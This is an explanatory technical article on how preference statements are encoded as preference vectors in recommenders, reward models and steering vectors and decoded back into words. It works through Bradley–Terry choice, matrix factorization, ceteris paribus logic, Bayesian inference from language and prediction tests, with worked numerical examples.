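# Translating preference statements into preference vectors and back

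## What a preference vector is and what translating it means

A preference statement is a sentence in which someone says what they like, dislike or need. For example, one of the 153 people asked to describe their taste in films for *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) wrote, "I like comedy movies because i feel happy whenever i watch them." Each participant also named five films they liked and five they disliked. A recommender (software that predicts which items a person will want) can use choices like these to compute a preference vector, which is a list of numbers that a model uses to predict or serve one person's choices. As an invented example, the comedy lover's vector might begin 0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and continue for another fifty entries. Real vectors are just as hard to read.

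The sentence and the vector represent the same taste but have different uses, so it is useful to translate between them. The person can read the sentence, argue with it and change it. A computer can multiply the vector against a large catalogue of films and sort the results. Sentences are also quick to produce. The participants took a median of 67 seconds to describe what they liked, and 174 seconds to find five films they liked. Encoding means turning preference statements into a preference vector. The input may also be a profile, which is a short text about a person's preferences written by that person or a language model. Decoding means turning a preference vector into a description in words.

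### From numbers to a choice

To compute with a film, a model needs numbers for it too. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text, an item or a user so that the geometry of the vectors reflects similarity or affinity. For example, in *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) write a short card for each film, listing its title, genres, director, cast and a plot summary, and pass it through a text encoder that returns 4,096 numbers.

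Write φ(x) for the embedding of an option x. The simplest preference vector is then a list θ of the same length, one weight for each number in the embedding, and the person's utility for x (how much they want it) is the weighted sum

u(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

This utility is linear, meaning each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. It therefore can't represent the preferences of someone who enjoys calm films and funny films but can't stand calm comedies, unless the embedding has an entry for that combination.

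Suppose we describe films by two qualities, calm and funny. Film A = (1, 0) is calm and not at all funny, and film B = (0, 1) is the reverse. A person with preference vector θ = (1.5, 0.5) likes both qualities but cares more about calm. For this person, film A has utility 1.5 and film B has utility 0.5, a difference of 1.0.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns that difference into a probability of choosing A:

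P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

With a difference of 1.0, the person picks A with probability 0.73. They pick B about one time in four, which in this model is noise rather than a change of taste. The probability depends only on the difference in utility, so adding ten points to every film's utility changes nothing. Doubling θ to (3, 1) keeps the order of the films but raises the probability of picking A to 0.88. The vector's direction therefore represents the person's tastes, and its length represents how consistently they act on them.

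In practice, researchers use the model in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the θ that makes them most probable. Wojtowicz and colleagues centre their paper on a problem with this inference. A single choice of A over B is equally good evidence that the person likes calm films and that the person dislikes funny ones. Bradley–Terry treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice, and two films described by 4,096 numbers each differ in many ways.

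### Where the vector sits

Preference vectors were first used in recommender systems, which represent each user with a user embedding, a vector learned from that person's behaviour. The classic way to learn it is matrix factorization. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes this method, which had succeeded in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings.

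The method starts from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most of the cells are empty. Every user gets a vector p and every film a vector q, typically of 20 to 100 numbers, and the predicted rating is the dot product q·p. Training looks for the vectors that minimise the squared error (r − q·p)² over the known ratings r, plus a penalty on the length of the vectors to limit overfitting. Gradient descent does this one rating at a time, adjusting both vectors slightly to reduce the error. Alternating least squares fixes the film vectors and solves for the user vectors, then fixes the user vectors and solves for the film vectors, and repeats. Good versions first account for the overall average, for films that everyone rates highly and for users who rate everything harshly, so that the dot product only has to model how well the film suits the user.

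Suppose the model predicts that the person will rate film A 1.5 points above average, and the person rates it 2.0 above. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving out the penalty, one step of gradient descent moves the user's vector from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.55, 0.5) and the film's vector from (1, 0) to (1.075, 0.025). The film's "funny" value rises because someone who likes funny films rated it higher than predicted. We labeled the axes "calm" and "funny" for this example, but the algorithm normally learns unlabeled axes by fitting the ratings. Koren and colleagues say that the resulting dimensions may be obvious, like comedy versus drama, or "completely uninterpretable". They could interpret the first axis in the Netflix data, which ran from lowbrow comedies and horror to serious films with strong female leads, but they did so afterwards, by looking at where the films fell along it.

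A preference vector can also sit in a reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score how good a response is. Developers of chat assistants train language models to produce responses that score well on a reward model. An ordinary reward model has one set of weights for everybody. *LoRe* (2025) instead uses a basis, a small set of directions shared by all users, and gives each user their own weights over it. For a new user, the method learns only the weights, from a few comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) writes the reward as r = w·φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response, and each entry of φ scores a style such as conciseness or formality. This is the linear utility again, with w in place of θ. The approach is also closely related to matrix factorization, as *LoRe* describes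 it as splitting a table of users against items into user weights and a reward basis. The table is filled in from pairwise comparisons instead of the ratings used by the recommender above.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows when such weights cannot be read one by one, as in "0.7 on conciseness". *LoRe* requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so with a single basis direction it cannot represent two people who want opposite things. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, but the individual weights then no longer have a fixed meaning, because multiplying the basis by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged.

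Replacing the directions "calm" and "funny" in the film example with "calm plus funny" and "calm minus funny" changes the person's weights from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.5), since 1.0 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1.5, 0.5). The person's preferences and the 0.73 for film A stay the same, but a decoder that put the first weight into words would now describe the person differently. The data can determine only the reward function that the basis and weights produce together, so a description has to be about that function. Recommenders have the same problem, because rotating all the user and film vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

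The most recent place to put a preference vector is among a language model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a steering vector as a direction in activation space that shifts the model's outputs towards some behaviour when scaled and added to the activations. A steering vector can be specific to one person. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) look at conversations in which a user reacts to a first answer with a request like "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". They record the model's activations for the first and revised answers, take the difference, and average the differences over that user's conversations. They hypothesise that averaging removes what is peculiar to one conversation and keeps what the user repeatedly asks for,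 and they tested this on simulated users. When the user asks something new, Wang and colleagues multiply the averaged direction by a strength and add it to the activations while the model writes its answer.

This vector changes which response the model generates, whereas θ scores options that already exist. Testing whether the vector predicts anything about the person requires generating one response with it and one without, then asking which the person prefers. The vector is also harder to access than θ. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models encode user preferences in a sparse set of specialised attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another), but notes that its method needs access to the model's internals. Customers who can reach a model only through a company's interface don't have that access.

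### What a good translation has to do

There is usually no single correct translation to compare against. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, point out that a recommender can learn an embedding from a clear signal, the next item the user chooses, whereas many different texts can be valid summaries of the same user. They therefore judge a profile by its usefulness, training a language model to write profiles and rewarding it when a profile, once encoded, lands near the item the user chose next.

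To work, a translation must first predict choices. An encoded vector should give high probability to what the person later picks. A decoded description should let a reader who has never seen the vector make the same predictions, and a true description can fail to do this. For example, "This person likes funny films" is true of θ = (1.5, 0.5) because the weight on funny is positive, but a reader with only that sentence would bet on film B, which has a 27% chance of being chosen under the model.

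A translation should also respond correctly to edits. Suppose the person had written "mostly something calm, though a laugh is welcome", then changes it to "calm and funny matter equally to me". The vector should change to something like (1.5, 1.5), which makes the person equally likely to choose A or B, and the weights on everything the person did not mention should stay the same. An encoder can predict choices well and still fail this test. If it had learned that people who write in long sentences tend to like calm films, it would predict many users' choices correctly, but the edit would barely change the vector it produces.

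A description should also match what the vector does. If every calm film in a catalogue is French and every French film is calm, "likes French films" predicts this person's choices as well as "likes calm films" does, until a loud French film is added. The vector has a weight on calm and none on French, so "likes French films" misdescribes it, but testing on the original catalogue can't show which description is wrong.

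The gap between effect and mechanism is even wider for steering vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes whether adding a vector changes the model's behaviour from whether the vector recreates a state the model would have computed by itself. Different vectors can produce the same behaviour, so "This direction makes answers shorter" may accurately describe a vector's effect without being evidence that the model represents the user as someone who likes short answers.

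These demands can conflict, often because what people say they want differs from what they do. Sanner and colleagues cite earlier findings that people subscribe to podcasts they aspire to but listen to others. A vector that perfectly encodes what such a person says will predict their listening badly. A vector fitted to behaviour, however, reflects habit and impulse as well as preference, which Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss as the "inversion problem". The person may read an accurate description of that vector and reject it. Accuracy on past choices can't settle whether the rejection shows that the description is wrong, that the vector is wrong, or only that the person would like to be different.

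### Why a prompt is not an encoding

The easiest way to use a preference statement is to rank items directly from its text, without a user vector. Sanner and colleagues gave a language model the words "I describe the movies I like as follows", then the participant's own description, then "Then I would also like" and the title of a film. They used the probability that the model assigned to the title as the film's score, and ranked films for each participant by these scores.

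One could argue that the model does encode a statement in its prompt, because the text changes the activations from which it computes its answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that prompting and steering both change the model's degree of belief in an underlying concept. In this account, the text in a prompt supplies evidence for the concept, and an added direction shifts the prior.

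The activations that a prompt produces are spread over many layers and words, mix the user's taste with the current question, and change with the next one. They contain no separate representation of the user that somebody could decode, compare with last month's version or correct. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a system that does have one. For each user, it stores steering directions and a strength for each of five preference dimensions, keeps them between interactions, and adjusts them in response to feedback.

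None of this makes prompting the worse choice, because the person can read and rewrite the text in the prompt, which most recommenders don't allow. But they cannot check how the model interpreted that text, such as whether it took "calm" to mean slow, quiet or old. Prompting also takes more computation. Sanner and colleagues used a model with 62 billion parameters to score 40 films for each person, and a shop with a million products would want to use dot products for its first pass. Tan and colleagues give efficient retrieval as one reason embeddings remain the dominant choice in recommendation.

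Wojtowicz and colleagues write that language models excel at parsing language, but that methods for turning natural-language expressions into preference representations, and back, "remain underdeveloped". They make this claim while introducing their own method, which attaches names to directions in an embedding space, and they offer no survey to support it, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. Some methods do exist, including one from Tan and colleagues that writes profiles and encodes them. The claim would be true in a more interesting sense if existing methods worked badly. For example, a vector encoded from a statement might predict choices worse than the same statement does in a prompt, or people might approve of descriptions that leave out what drives the vector's predictions. The claim could also be true only of decoding, or only of reward models and not recommenders.

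## What theory says a preference statement can fix

An ordinary sentence leaves most of the preference vector undetermined, so even a program that parsed every sentence perfectly would struggle to encode preference statements. Suppose someone says "I like calm films". In the linear model, the natural reading is that the weight on calm is positive, θ₁ > 0, but the sentence doesn't determine how large the weight is. Weights of 0.2 and 2 both fit. For two films that differ by one unit on calm and in nothing else, the Bradley–Terry model gives the calmer film a 0.55 probability of being chosen with the first weight and 0.88 with the second.

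Unlike a preference statement, a choice between two films doesn't single out one quality, and it leaves even the sign of each weight open. Picking film A = (1, 0) over film B = (0, 1) makes the half of the vector space where θ₁ > θ₂ more likely than the other half, without ruling anything out. The vectors (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −1.5) both lie in the favoured half and give the choice a probability of 0.73, although the second belongs to someone who dislikes calm films.

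### Other things being equal

A person who says they like calm films doesn't mean that they prefer every calm film to every loud one. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, prove that this reading fails once somebody makes two such statements. Suppose every high-paying job is at least as good as every low-paying one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. The first statement makes a high-paying job with long hours at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours, and the second makes the reverse true, so the two jobs must be equally good whatever the person thinks of them. Adding more statements doesn't help, because the options still fall into only three grades: those with every good quality, those with none, and everything in between.

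Doyle and Wellman's repair is to compare only options that are alike in other respects, though which respects count can vary with the context. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this reading with a conversation that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reports in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* Hansson had told his wife that a round table is better than a square one, meaning tables of much the same height, wood, finish and price. In the linear model, two films that differ only in calmness differ in utility by θ₁ times the difference in calmness, so on this reading "I like calm films" means only that θ₁ > 0.

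Boutilier and colleagues point out that such statements don't specify trade-offs. If someone prefers calm films to loud ones and funny films to unfunny ones, a calm, funny film is their best option and a loud, unfunny film is their worst. But these preferences don't determine whether they would choose a calm, unfunny film or a loud, funny one. This is a serious gap for a recommender, since hardly any two real films differ in only one quality.

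"Other things being equal" can also mean "other things being normal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, but not when the red is poisoned and the white isn't. If he means "equal", his statement covers any two wines that match in everything but colour, including two poisoned ones, whereas if he means "normal", it covers only ordinary wines. The first reading supports an encoder applying a weight across the whole catalogue, while the second supports applying it only to the kind of film the speaker had in mind, which may not have included, for example, calm documentaries about surgery.

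### Statements as inequalities

Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, give a general recipe for turning statements into constraints on a vector. They start from n yes-or-no attributes, which have 2n values in total (calm, not calm, funny, not funny and so on), and create one feature for each of the 2^(2n) = 4^n subsets of those values. An option scores 1 on a feature if it has all the values in the subset and 0 otherwise. Subsets that contain both a value and its opposite, such as "calm" and "not calm", always score 0. Dropping these and the empty subset leaves 3^n − 1 useful features.

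With two attributes, 8 of the 16 features are useful. The weights below are invented for the person in the previous section who enjoys calm films and funny films but can't stand calm comedies.

| Feature | Weight | Calm, funny | Calm, unfunny | Loud, funny | Loud, unfunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| funny | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not funny | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
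| calm and funny | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| calm and not funny | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not calm and funny | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not calm and not funny | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Utility** | | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The utility is still a weighted sum, but it now represents a taste that two weights could not. Domshlak and Joachims prove that a sum of this kind can represent any preference ordering over the options, since at worst every complete description can have its own weight.

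Each statement then becomes one or more inequalities. "Calm films are good" becomes w(calm) > 0, and "I prefer calm films to funny ones" becomes w(calm) > w(funny). Many vectors satisfy any such list of inequalities, so Domshlak and Joachims take the shortest vector that satisfies each one with a margin of 1. They show that this vector is the most probable if one assumes beforehand that weights follow a bell curve centred on zero.

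That assumption adds a lot that the person didn't say. For "I prefer calm films to funny ones" on its own, the shortest solution is a weight of 0.5 on calm and −0.5 on funny. Someone whose true weights are 1.5 and 0.5 could sincerely say the same sentence, but the encoding would represent them as disliking comedy. The size of both weights comes from the margin, which the person never mentioned.

The number of features grows quickly with the number of attributes, passing a trillion at 20. Domshlak and Joachims never write the features out, because their optimisation needs only the dot products between options, and they can compute those from the number of attribute values that two options share.

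They tested the method on film ratings from the 45 most active users of a public dataset. The dataset contained no general statements, so they used a decision-tree program to derive rules from each user's ratings, such as a preference for 1980s thrillers over non-classic horror, and treated the rules as statements. The resulting vectors put about 27% of film pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24% for the complete set of rules and 50% for guessing. General statements also produced fewer errors than comparisons between individual films. This is decent evidence that converting statements into vectors loses little information. It doesn't show how well people's own sentences would work, because the statements tested were summaries of the same ratings they were used to predict.

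### Learned axes have no names

Domshlak and Joachims could write w(calm) because their attributes came with names. A recommender that learns its axes from ratings has no such names to use, because rotating its user and film vectors together changes no prediction. For any rotation R, RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

(Rθ)·(Rφ(x)) = θᵀRᵀRφ(x) = θ·φ(x).

A quarter turn, for example, takes θ = (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), film A to (0, 1) and film B to (−1, 0). The utilities are still 1.5 and 0.5, but anyone who read the first entry as "calm" would conclude that this person dislikes calm films. More ratings can't rule out the rotation, and neither can the usual penalty on vector length, since rotation leaves lengths unchanged.

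Ratings can't distinguish embeddings from a rotated copy of them, so choosing the axes requires something else. One candidate is sparsity, the assumption that each person cares about only a few things. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights changes under rotation. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but an eighth of a turn makes it (0.71, 0.71), with a sum of 1.41. If user embeddings are sums of a few tastes drawn from a long list, such a penalty may recover the right axes, but it can't determine what each axis represents or which end is which.

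If people label which films are calm, a researcher can fit the direction that separates those films from the rest, and that direction turns with the films under any rotation. Preference statements can also identify a direction when many users have both a vector and a statement, because users who say they like calm films should lie further along it than the others. That direction will also reflect whatever else those users share, such as their age. Wojtowicz and colleagues have an advantage because they describe films with a fixed text encoder, which can also process the word "calm".

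Even when a preference statement names its axis, "other things being equal" is ambiguous because it leaves open which things are held equal. A person with weights of 0.5 on calmness c and 1.5 on funniness f has utility 0.5c + 1.5f. If films are instead described by calmness and total mood t = c + f, the same utility becomes −1.0c + 1.5t. This person likes calm when funniness is fixed but dislikes it when total mood is fixed, because a calmer film must then be less funny. An encoder therefore needs information about what the speaker was holding equal as well as what "calm" refers to.

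### Needs and conditions

The statements so far have expressed tastes, which a person will trade against each other, unlike needs. Suppose a wheelchair user says that a cinema must be accessible, and a recommender stores this as a weight of 5, alongside a weight of 1 on film quality, rated from 0 to 10. An accessible cinema showing a film of quality 3 scores 5 + 3 = 8, so the recommender ranks it below an inaccessible cinema showing a film of quality 9, which scores 9.

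Raising the weight to 11 fixes this, since film quality can never add more than 10. But if a developer then adds a feature for closeness worth up to 6 points, the cinema with stairs, which is next door, wins by 15 to 14. A finite weight is safe only while somebody keeps checking that the other features can't together outweigh it. Even without the closeness feature, when the accessible cinema led by 14 to 9, the Bradley–Terry model gave the person a 0.7% chance of choosing a building they couldn't enter.

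The accurate way to encode the need for accessibility is as a constraint, so that the system chooses the cinema with the highest θ·φ(x) among the accessible ones. A person's preferences then consist of a vector and a list of requirements. If no cinema qualifies, the system returns nothing, which may be what the person wants. An ordering by priority is less strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Alice, who is looking for a flat, ranks price above neighbourhood and compares flats on price first. If accessibility came first in the same way, better films could not make up for a lack of it, but the system could still rank the cinemas when none was accessible.

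It is hard to tell a requirement from a preference by wording alone. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) had pairs of people play a flight-booking game. One player received random weights between −1 and 1 on eight features of flights, and had to chat with the other player to get them to book the flights that best fit those weights. One of these players wrote, "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" That sounds like a requirement, but no weight in the game could go below −1. An encoder that turned every "never" into a constraint would hide flights that this player would have taken at the right price. But treating a real requirement as a preference could send a wheelchair user somewhere that can only be reached by stairs, so when the wording is unclear it seems better to ask.

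Conditional preferences also need more than one weight per quality. A diner in Boutilier and colleagues' paper prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish but red with the vegetables. A single weight on white wine would have to be positive with the fish and negative with the vegetables. Boutilier and colleagues store such preferences in a CP-net, a graph in which each attribute has a table of preferences for every setting of the attributes it depends on.

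A CP-net stays close to the diner's statements and makes the best meal easy to find, but comparing two arbitrary meals can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that the problem is NP-hard even for graphs without cycles, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Numerical scores are more convenient for a recommender that ranks a catalogue, and adding a combined feature can provide them. With weights of 2 on fish soup, −1 on white wine and 2 on the two together, fish with white scores 3, fish with red 2, vegetable with red 0 and vegetable with white −1, which is the order the diner's statements imply. The sizes of the weights are again arbitrary.

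### Inferring a vector from someone's words

If a sentence doesn't contain a size, an encoder can still make a reasonable guess at one. The Bayesian account treats a statement s as evidence produced by a speaker whose preferences are θ:

P(θ | s) ∝ P(s | θ) P(θ).

The prior P(θ) describes what people tend to like before anyone has spoken, and P(s | θ) is a model of how somebody with those preferences would talk. Suppose weights on calm follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and people say "I like calm films" whenever their weight is positive. The expected weight after hearing the sentence is then 0.8. In a population with a standard deviation of 2 it is 1.6. The same words give a different number because the size came from the prior. (The posterior can in turn serve as a prior for interpreting the person's later choices.)

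In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built such a model for a game in which a learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. A teacher, who can see each shape's value (between −10 and 10 points), sends the learner messages. The model identifies which features a message is about and scores how positive it sounds, then treats that score as a noisy measurement of the features' value. Each feature's weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 25, and the measurement noise has variance ½.

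One teacher wrote, "The light-blue squares are high valued", which the program scored at +13. Precisions (one divided by the variance) add, so the prior precision of 1/25 and the message's precision of 2 give a new precision of 2.04 and a new variance of 0.49. The message moves the estimate from 0 to 13 × 2 / 2.04 = 12.7 and cuts its standard deviation from 5 to 0.7.

Most of this apparent information isn't in the six words. The 13 comes from an off-the-shelf sentiment scorer whose output Sumers and colleagues multiplied by 30, a factor they tuned for the purpose. The estimate is also higher than the value of any shape in the game. The sentence supports the positive sign well, but the confidence about the size comes from the tuning.

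Some messages can only be understood in context. "Keep it up excellent" doesn't mention a shape, so the model applies the praise to whatever the learner has just collected. Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" learner with two more assumptions about how teachers talk. It treats a mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each message it lowers its estimate for every feature the teacher didn't mention. When they paired the learners with new human teachers, the literal version earned 34.7% of the available points and the pragmatic version earned 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score, earned 44.3%.

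The pragmatic learner lowers the weights on qualities that a statement doesn't mention, which breaks the previous section's rule to leave those weights unchanged. Either approach can be right, depending on why the qualities were left out. A teacher who can see every value and wants a high score will mention the valuable shapes, so the learner can infer that the omitted ones are probably worth less. Somebody who writes two sentences about films has no such reason to be complete, and lowering the weight on everything they omitted would be a mistake.

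Lin and colleagues model the speaker more explicitly. When a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", the request identifies a flight, and its wording is a clue to why the customer wants it. Suppose the JetBlue flight is also the expensive one, and the customer is equally likely beforehand to like JetBlue or to like expensive flights. Either taste would explain the choice of flight. But suppose a customer describing their own taste would say "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 if they like JetBlue and 0.1 if they like expensive flights. If "JetBlue" and "expensive" identify the flight equally well, a customer who only wants to identify it would say "JetBlue" with probability 0.5. Lin and colleagues assume that speakers give equal weight to identifying the flight and describing their preferences, so the probability of "JetBlue" is ½(0.5) + ½(0.9) = 0.7 for a customer who likes JetBlue and 0.3 for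 one who likes expensive flights. After hearing "JetBlue", the listener therefore favours a taste for JetBlue by 70 to 30.

In the test, each model chose among three new flights, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The model that used only the flight the customer had referred to was right 52.8% of the time, the one that used only the customer's wording 57.8%, and the one that used both 59.1%. Using both had a small but statistically significant advantage over wording alone, which grew over a conversation. Customers kept mentioning the same few features, while each new flight gave some information about all eight. A model given the exact weights of three randomly chosen features and nothing about the other five would score 60.2%. Even customers who tried to describe all their preferences left the trade-offs between features ambiguous.

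### The inversion problem

Both experiments assigned the speakers their preferences. The flight customers could look up their θ on the screen, so a perfect listener could in principle have recovered it. Outside the laboratory, people can't look up their preferences. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms trained on behaviour predict what people do, although the aim was to learn what they want, and that inferring what people want from what they do requires a theory of how minds produce behaviour.

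Their example is an imaginary pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders bigger ones. It predicts what the owner will eat very well, but the owner would rather not have it. More data would only increase the pantry's confidence in its predictions. They also cite an audit which found that Facebook's feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different race or religion than the user, although users said they valued those posts just as much.

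Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend surveys that ask people for their considered preferences, using small samples to learn how behaviour relates to those preferences. But another of their examples shows that what people say is also behaviour, so it is not always a reliable guide to what they think. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports learns what radiologists say about an X-ray, which can differ from their best judgement. Some studies suggest that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift.

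In the notation used here, suppose choices measure θ + b, where b is the pull of habit and impulse, and statements measure θ + a, where a is the pull of aspiration. With enough data, an encoder could learn both sums exactly. If a person's choices imply a weight of 2.0 on Doritos and their statements imply 0.5, then b − a = 1.5, but θ could still be 0.5, 2.0 or something else. Only an assumption about a or b can determine θ. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

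*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* proposes that any inferred quantity should support good predictions in a wide variety of situations, not just the one that produced the training data. This is a stricter test than accuracy on past data. The estimate from the pantry might fail it in a supermarket, where the pantry's owner walks past the large bags, but a craving that the owner had everywhere would pass. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) suggests using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out their own preferences. This could mean showing people a description of their preference vector and letting them revise it, although each revision would be another statement with its own a.

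## Prediction tests of turning text into user vectors

An encoder has to infer whatever a sentence leaves out, and researchers usually test these inferences against behaviour. They take people's histories of ratings or purchases and hide the most recent part of each. They then encode some text about each person as a vector, rank a set of items by how closely they match it, and check how high the hidden items rank. User embeddings learned from behaviour serve as the baseline.

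Most papers report recall@10 and NDCG@10. When each person has one hidden item among 100 candidates, recall@10 is the share of people whose hidden item is ranked in the top ten, and a random order gives 0.10 on average. NDCG@10 also depends on the hidden item's position. It is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and 0 below that. Scores from papers that rank different numbers of items aren't comparable, because finding one film among 100 is much easier than finding one among 10,000.

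### A direction for "funny"

The least demanding method trains one direction for each word. A recommender's axes have no names, but labels from people can supply some. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) used tags as labels. Tags are words that users of the film-rating site MovieLens attach to films. Their recommender learned its film vectors from ratings alone. For each tag, they looked for a direction along which the tagged films lie further than the others. They call this direction a concept activation vector, after a technique for checking whether an image classifier has learned a concept such as stripes.

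For the tag "violent", the positive examples are the films to which a user applied it, and the negative examples are films that the same user tagged with something else. Users who never applied "violent" are left out because they may not know the tag. One version pools everybody's examples and fits a classifier. The other only compares films tagged by the same user, because two people can agree that one film is more violent than another and still disagree about how violent a film must be to earn the tag. This second version uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with "more violent" in place of "preferred". If g is the direction for "violent", the model gives film i a probability of σ(g·φ(i) − g·φ(j)) of being more violent than film j.

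On 164 popular tags, the second version ordered 80.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. This figure probably overstates how well the directions capture the qualities. Göpfert and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew each film's true level of every quality. On this data, the method ordered 96.8% of the tagged pairs correctly, but its ranking of the whole catalogue had a correlation of only 0.67 with the true ranking. An encoder can therefore predict who will tag what very accurately and still rank the films in between imprecisely.

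When a user asks for something less violent, the recommender can move the user's vector against the violence direction, but the developer still has to choose how far. A linear model also can't accurately represent someone who likes moderately violent films, because a person whose utility is a weighted sum must want either as much violence as possible or as little as possible. Göpfert and colleagues address this by looking for the direction in a hidden layer of a neural recommender, before later layers transform the space nonlinearly. This raised accuracy on MovieLens slightly, to 82.0%.

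Later work tries to avoid using the tags. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) finds directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The paper tests these directions on descriptions of audiences such as Tarantino fans. The correct answers again come from behaviour, since a user counts as a fan after watching three films with matching titles.

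### From titles to tastes

Tags exist only for items that enough people have tagged, but a language model's training data already includes text about most films. In *Language Representations Can Be What Recommenders Need*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a recommender they could build from what the model had learned. They passed only each item's title through a frozen language model to get a vector z for the item. A user's z was the average of the vectors for the items in their history. They trained only a matrix W, shared by all users, which maps both item and user vectors into a new space, e = Wz, where users should lie close to the items they chose.

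The results depended heavily on the language model. On Amazon's films and television, matrix factorization reached a recall@20 of 0.057, and LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of who chose what, reached 0.085. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached only 0.042, while Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached 0.103 and the best embedding model reached 0.115. Recall was lower on books, where the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.066 and LightGCN scored 0.072. On all three of Sheng and colleagues' datasets, recall rose with model size across the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

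Sheng and colleagues take this as a sign that language models implicitly encode which items appeal to the same people. Films with gay themes, for example, have dissimilar titles and are scattered in the language model's space, but W brings them together. A good deal of the performance comes from W itself. On video games, the vectors from one commercial embedding model scored 0.088 without W and 0.137 with it. The test data may also have been in the language models' training data, so Sheng and colleagues repeated their later experiments on a newer dataset.

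None of this encodes a preference statement, because the "text about the user" is a list of titles. In the closest experiment, ChatGPT wrote one request for each test user, who had one target item. Mixing the request's vector into the user's, as (1 − α)e_user + α·e_request, raised the share of MovieLens users whose target reached the top five from 0.079 to 0.470. This gain is large, but if ChatGPT saw the target when it wrote each request, the task is closer to search than to learning someone's taste. The comparison model for this test was in fact built for product search.

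Sheng and colleagues then replaced the matrix with a small neural network and a step that shares information between connected users and items. The resulting model, AlphaRec, outperformed every model they compared it with, including some that combined text with embeddings learned from behaviour. *Textual User Taste* (2026), whose examples come from music, reports that written taste profiles complement behavioural embeddings but don't replace them. Both findings could be right. AlphaRec starts with only titles, but it uses behaviour to determine which titles go into a user's average, to train the network, and to determine which users' vectors are mixed into each item's.

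### Training the writer

An average of title vectors is as unreadable as any other user embedding. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangPTune, a system that first describes the user in readable text. A language model reads four items from a person's history, along with the person's reviews, and writes a profile. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector. LangPTune then ranks the whole catalogue by the dot product of this vector with each item's vector.

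They train the writer by having it produce two profiles, p and p′, for the same person. Each profile leads to a ranking, and each ranking has a quality U, measured by NDCG. Training then adjusts the writer's probabilities π so that

ln[π_new(p)/π_old(p)] − ln[π_new(p′)/π_old(p′)] ≈ η(U(p) − U(p′)),

where η sets the size of the step. With η = 10 and a difference in quality of 0.1, for example, the writer becomes e ≈ 2.7 times more likely to produce p relative to p′ than it was before. Between rounds of this, Gao and colleagues train the encoder to place profiles nearer to the items that people chose.

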